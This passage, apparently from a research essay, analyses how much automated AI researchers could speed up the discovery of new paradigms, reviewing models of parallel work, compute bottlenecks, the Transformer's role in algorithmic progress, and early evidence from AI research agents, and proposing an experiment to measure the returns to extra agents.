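For new architectures and training methods, Liang puts ν close to 1, so extra copies achieve almost nothing even when AI does all the thinking. Faster thinking still helps, because an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could produce a year's worth of insights in a few days. The effort exponent p would then be about 0 for extra copies and about 1 for thinking speed. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, speed also helps more than extra copies, but the difference is much smaller.

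Liang assumes that insight is serial and does not derive this from the model. The reason given is that each breakthrough depends on understanding the one before. But many researchers can look for the next step at the same time, and whoever finds it can tell the others. Adding copies of an automated researcher would fail to speed up the search only if each step also takes a minimum amount of thinking that can't be divided among them.

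| What takes up the year | Time to the paradigm with 30 times as many researchers | Time with researchers who think 30 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Trying ideas until one works | 7 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Half trying ideas, half indivisible thinking | 2.1 years | 7 weeks |
| Indivisible thinking | 4 years | 7 weeks |
| Waiting for experiments | 4 years | 4 years |

Liang takes the position in the third row, but the evidence for it is limited. Much of it concerns how much time AI saves people, such as a 2025 trial by METR in which AI tools made 16 experienced programmers 19% slower. Those tools are now old, and the trial did not measure discovery. Liang also cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that if parallel work helped, AI companies would already have moved thousands of researchers onto their hardest problems. But a company that did so would pay the whole cost and keep only part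 of the benefit, so its reluctance is weak evidence that the method wouldn't work.

Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail if AI systems become able to learn during a task, because the share of novel decisions would then shrink as the work went on. Liang thinks this ability requires an architectural breakthrough. So extra copies could not speed up the discovery that would remove the bottleneck.

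Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra researchers speed up progress until there are more of them than current tools can coordinate, and that beyond that point they add nothing. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. Better tools raise this limit, such as Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

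The ceiling matters because the possible increase is so large. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs, a leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers on its computers, while such companies now employ thousands. Trammell thinks AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with all of the others' knowledge. That could raise the ceiling sharply once, when AI takes over research, but later increases would depend on further research into coordination. In that case p is not constant, and could be fairly high for the first tenfold increase in researchers and zero for the last.

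Copies of one AI also tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that one Einstein and one Bohr together might have advanced quantum mechanics sooner than a hundred Einsteins. If 1,000 copies came up with only 20 different ideas, the arrival rate would rise at most 20-fold, which makes p about 0.43. This would add to the narrowing of attention that Lu and colleagues describe among human computer scientists. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones by training the copies differently, but says that today's AI teams are much less varied.

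### Ideas or experiments

If computers are the scarce input, even fast thinkers have to wait. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. They use a standard formula:

research input = (γ × K^s + (1 − γ) × L^s)^(1/s), where s = 1 − 1/σ

K is the computing power available for experiments, L is labour, and γ is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is high when a laboratory can easily replace one input with the other. The next table shows how much a 900-fold rise in labour increases research input if computing power stays fixed and the two inputs have equal weights and start out equal in amount.

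| σ | What it means | Rise in research input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Extra labour is useless without more experiments | None |
| 0.5 | Labour is a poor replacement for experiments | 2-fold |
| 1 | An intermediate case | 30-fold |
| 2.58 | Labour easily replaces experiments | About 300-fold |

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ lie at opposite ends of this table. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. If K is simply computing power, this increase suggests that computing power and labor substitute easily for each other, with an estimated σ of 2.58.

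But an experiment on a small model may not show what works on a large one, so in the second version K is the number of experiments that a company can run near the size of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive as the models grew, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Both estimates also concern the quality of algorithms in general, and searching for a new paradigm might need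 less computing power than refining an existing one, because it can start small, or more, because its results are harder to predict.

### Where past advances came from

One way to find out is to ask how much of past progress came from large changes of method, and how much computing power it took to recognise them. By an earlier estimate, training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that gain by testing innovations one at a time on small models. Most of the innovations saved less than half the computing power. Together with the switch to the Transformer, they gave a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. Small improvements overlap, so a workforce that produces many of them gains less than the separate results suggest.

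The Transformer was different because its advantage grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, the older type of network it replaced. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the Transformer's advantage as 6.3-fold for training runs of 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues extend the trend to the scale of 2023 and account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The Transformer contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributes another factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

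Everything else comes to about 2.6-fold. By this estimate, researchers who refined 8 times as fast would soon have run out of small improvements and had little to do until somebody found another advance as large as the Transformer. The Transformer may not be a paradigm in its own right, but it is the closest thing to one in these data. The result therefore suggests that the arrival rate of paradigms matters more, and faster refinement less, than smooth models of software progress imply.

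The 2023 estimate rests on a long extrapolation, though, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations and the estimate is for about 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues also left out improvements made after the main stage of training and uncertain estimates of the gains from better data. Epoch AI's essay argues that better data may account for much of the progress, partly because AI systems have recently improved without much growth in training compute. Preparing better data is refinement, and AI could plausibly speed it up a good deal.

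A change whose value grows with scale may also bring benefits slowly if the stock of computers is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms improve AI only if there is enough training compute to use them. Automated researchers could then greatly improve algorithms but see little benefit until more computers arrived. The Transformer was a less extreme case, since Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its advantage was already about 77-fold at the scale of 2017, the year it was invented.

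The scale of experiments also affects whether researchers notice a good idea. They would have noticed the Transformer even in the smallest experiments, where it was several times better than the LSTM, while no later component they tested was even twice as good as what it replaced. Epoch AI's essay suggests that training a model to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time on a system as small as GPT-2, even if somebody had thought of it. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, says that many innovations look good at small scale and fail at large scale.

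Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10^15 operations and raises it a thousandfold at 10^25. Researchers have to test such an algorithm at many scales to learn how much it helps. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* sorts past advances by whether they help small models or only large ones, and suggests that needing large amounts of compute to develop and validate advances makes a software explosion harder. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes a similar division and concludes that compute-dependent advances often bring the largest gains in capability.

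Suppose a laboratory's computers can test 100 candidate paradigms a year at full scale, and one candidate in 400 works. The average wait is then four years, no matter how many agents propose candidates or how fast they think. But if the agents had good enough judgement to reject three quarters of the failures before the full-scale test, about one tested candidate in 100 would work, and the wait would fall to about a year. Whitfill and Wu's second model includes a term for the gain from predicting large-scale results from small experiments, but they hold it constant. If AI gets better at such predictions, the arrival rate can rise even when experiments are the bottleneck.

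### What AI researchers have done so far

There is some evidence that AI systems can judge research ideas well. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which AI systems, in some situations, predicted more accurately than human experts which ideas would succeed. It describes the test as choosing which of two ideas will do better on benchmarks. This skill is useful for refining an existing paradigm. It is less clearly useful for finding a new one, which may do worse on benchmarks at first and resembles few of the past results that an AI could learn from.

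*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) is the most direct test of whether AI agents can have and pursue research ideas. Researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' own authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress towards answering the questions. Two questions are a small sample, and six days is a short time. Still, working on a question that somebody else has judged worth asking should be easier than finding a new paradigm.

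The engineering result is also evidence about how fast new paradigms arrive, because AI can speed up the discovery of an idea without coming up with it. Suppose testing an idea takes a researcher one week of thought and four weeks of engineering. If agents do the engineering, the same researcher can test five times as many ideas, and new paradigms could arrive up to five times as often, even if every idea still came from a person. The gain would be smaller if there were not enough computing power for five times as many experiments.

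According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic estimates that AI did 1% of its research and development by itself in March 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising only at a high level. OpenAI says nearly every one of its teams uses AI assistance. Both companies are describing their own products, and the figures do not separate work on a new approach from work on the current one. If the 26% were a share of working time and AI did that part instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, so research would be at most 1.35 times as fast.

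Chan and colleagues also mention an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. In another project, AI systems found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts had. Finding a better answer to an already defined problem is closer to refinement than to a new paradigm.

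Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR have a model that would explain this pattern. *Does AI speed up research?* compares improving an algorithm to picking apples, and an AI agent to a robot that can reach up to a certain height. The robot clears the apples within reach, including some that people had missed, and then its returns fall sharply. In March 2026 agents seemed able to find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's time. In this model, more copies of the same AI would find the easier improvements sooner but wouldn't find the harder ones, so p for paradigms would be close to zero until better AI arrived.

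Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen drew a similar distinction between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since producing many ideas is easy. One doctoral student doubted that the language models of the time could produce paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance. Eleven of the interviewees raised computing power as a possible limit.

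Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. Both groups may be biased. Company researchers see new systems first, but their employers need investors, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join. Some academics said that talk of an intelligence explosion could harm their reputations. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part, and the interviews took place before the rise in automated work that Anthropic reports for 2026. The question also concerned automating AI research as people do it now, which would mostly be refinement.

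### An experiment that would measure p

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and measuring how much further the larger groups get. He suggests the problem of training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. This would measure the return to extra copies in refinement. To measure p for paradigms, the experimenters would have to record whether each group found a different approach. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest one criterion, which is whether the approach's advantage grows with scale, as the Transformer's did.

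If a fraction f of the groups succeed within the period t, their arrival rate is:

h = −ln(1 − f) / t

Comparing groups of N1 and N2 agents then gives the exponent:

p = ln(h2/h1) / ln(N2/N1)

Suppose 20% of groups of ten agents find a new approach, and 50% of groups of a thousand. A hundred times as many agents then gives 3.1 times the arrival rate, so p is about 0.25. With ten groups of each size, the 95% range for p would be roughly −0.1 to 0.6, which includes zero. With fifty groups of each size, it would be about 0.1 to 0.4. If each agent cost $1,000 to run, the fifty large groups alone would cost $50 million, so only a large company or a government could pay for the full experiment.

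The total computing power for experiments should be the same for small and large groups, because a takeoff driven by software would multiply researchers without multiplying computers. A second series could vary that computing power while keeping the number of agents fixed, which would show whether ideas or experiments limit progress. A third could give small groups more time to think. If Liang is right, groups of ten given a hundred times as long should do far better than groups of a thousand.

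The hardest part is finding discoveries that the agents don't already know about. The Transformer, for example, is in every current model's training data. Experimenters could train a model only on text written before a discovery, but with less training data it would be weaker than current systems. They could instead use unpublished results, as in the test with the NeurIPS papers. Few of those would be as large as a paradigm, so they could estimate p separately for minor, moderate and major discoveries. If p fell steadily as the discoveries got larger, it would probably be lower still for paradigms.

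AI companies' ordinary work could also provide evidence. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI labour. To estimate p, the reports would also have to include how much of each went into approaches outside the company's main line of research, and which searches found nothing. Published papers cannot provide this information because they mostly record successful searches.
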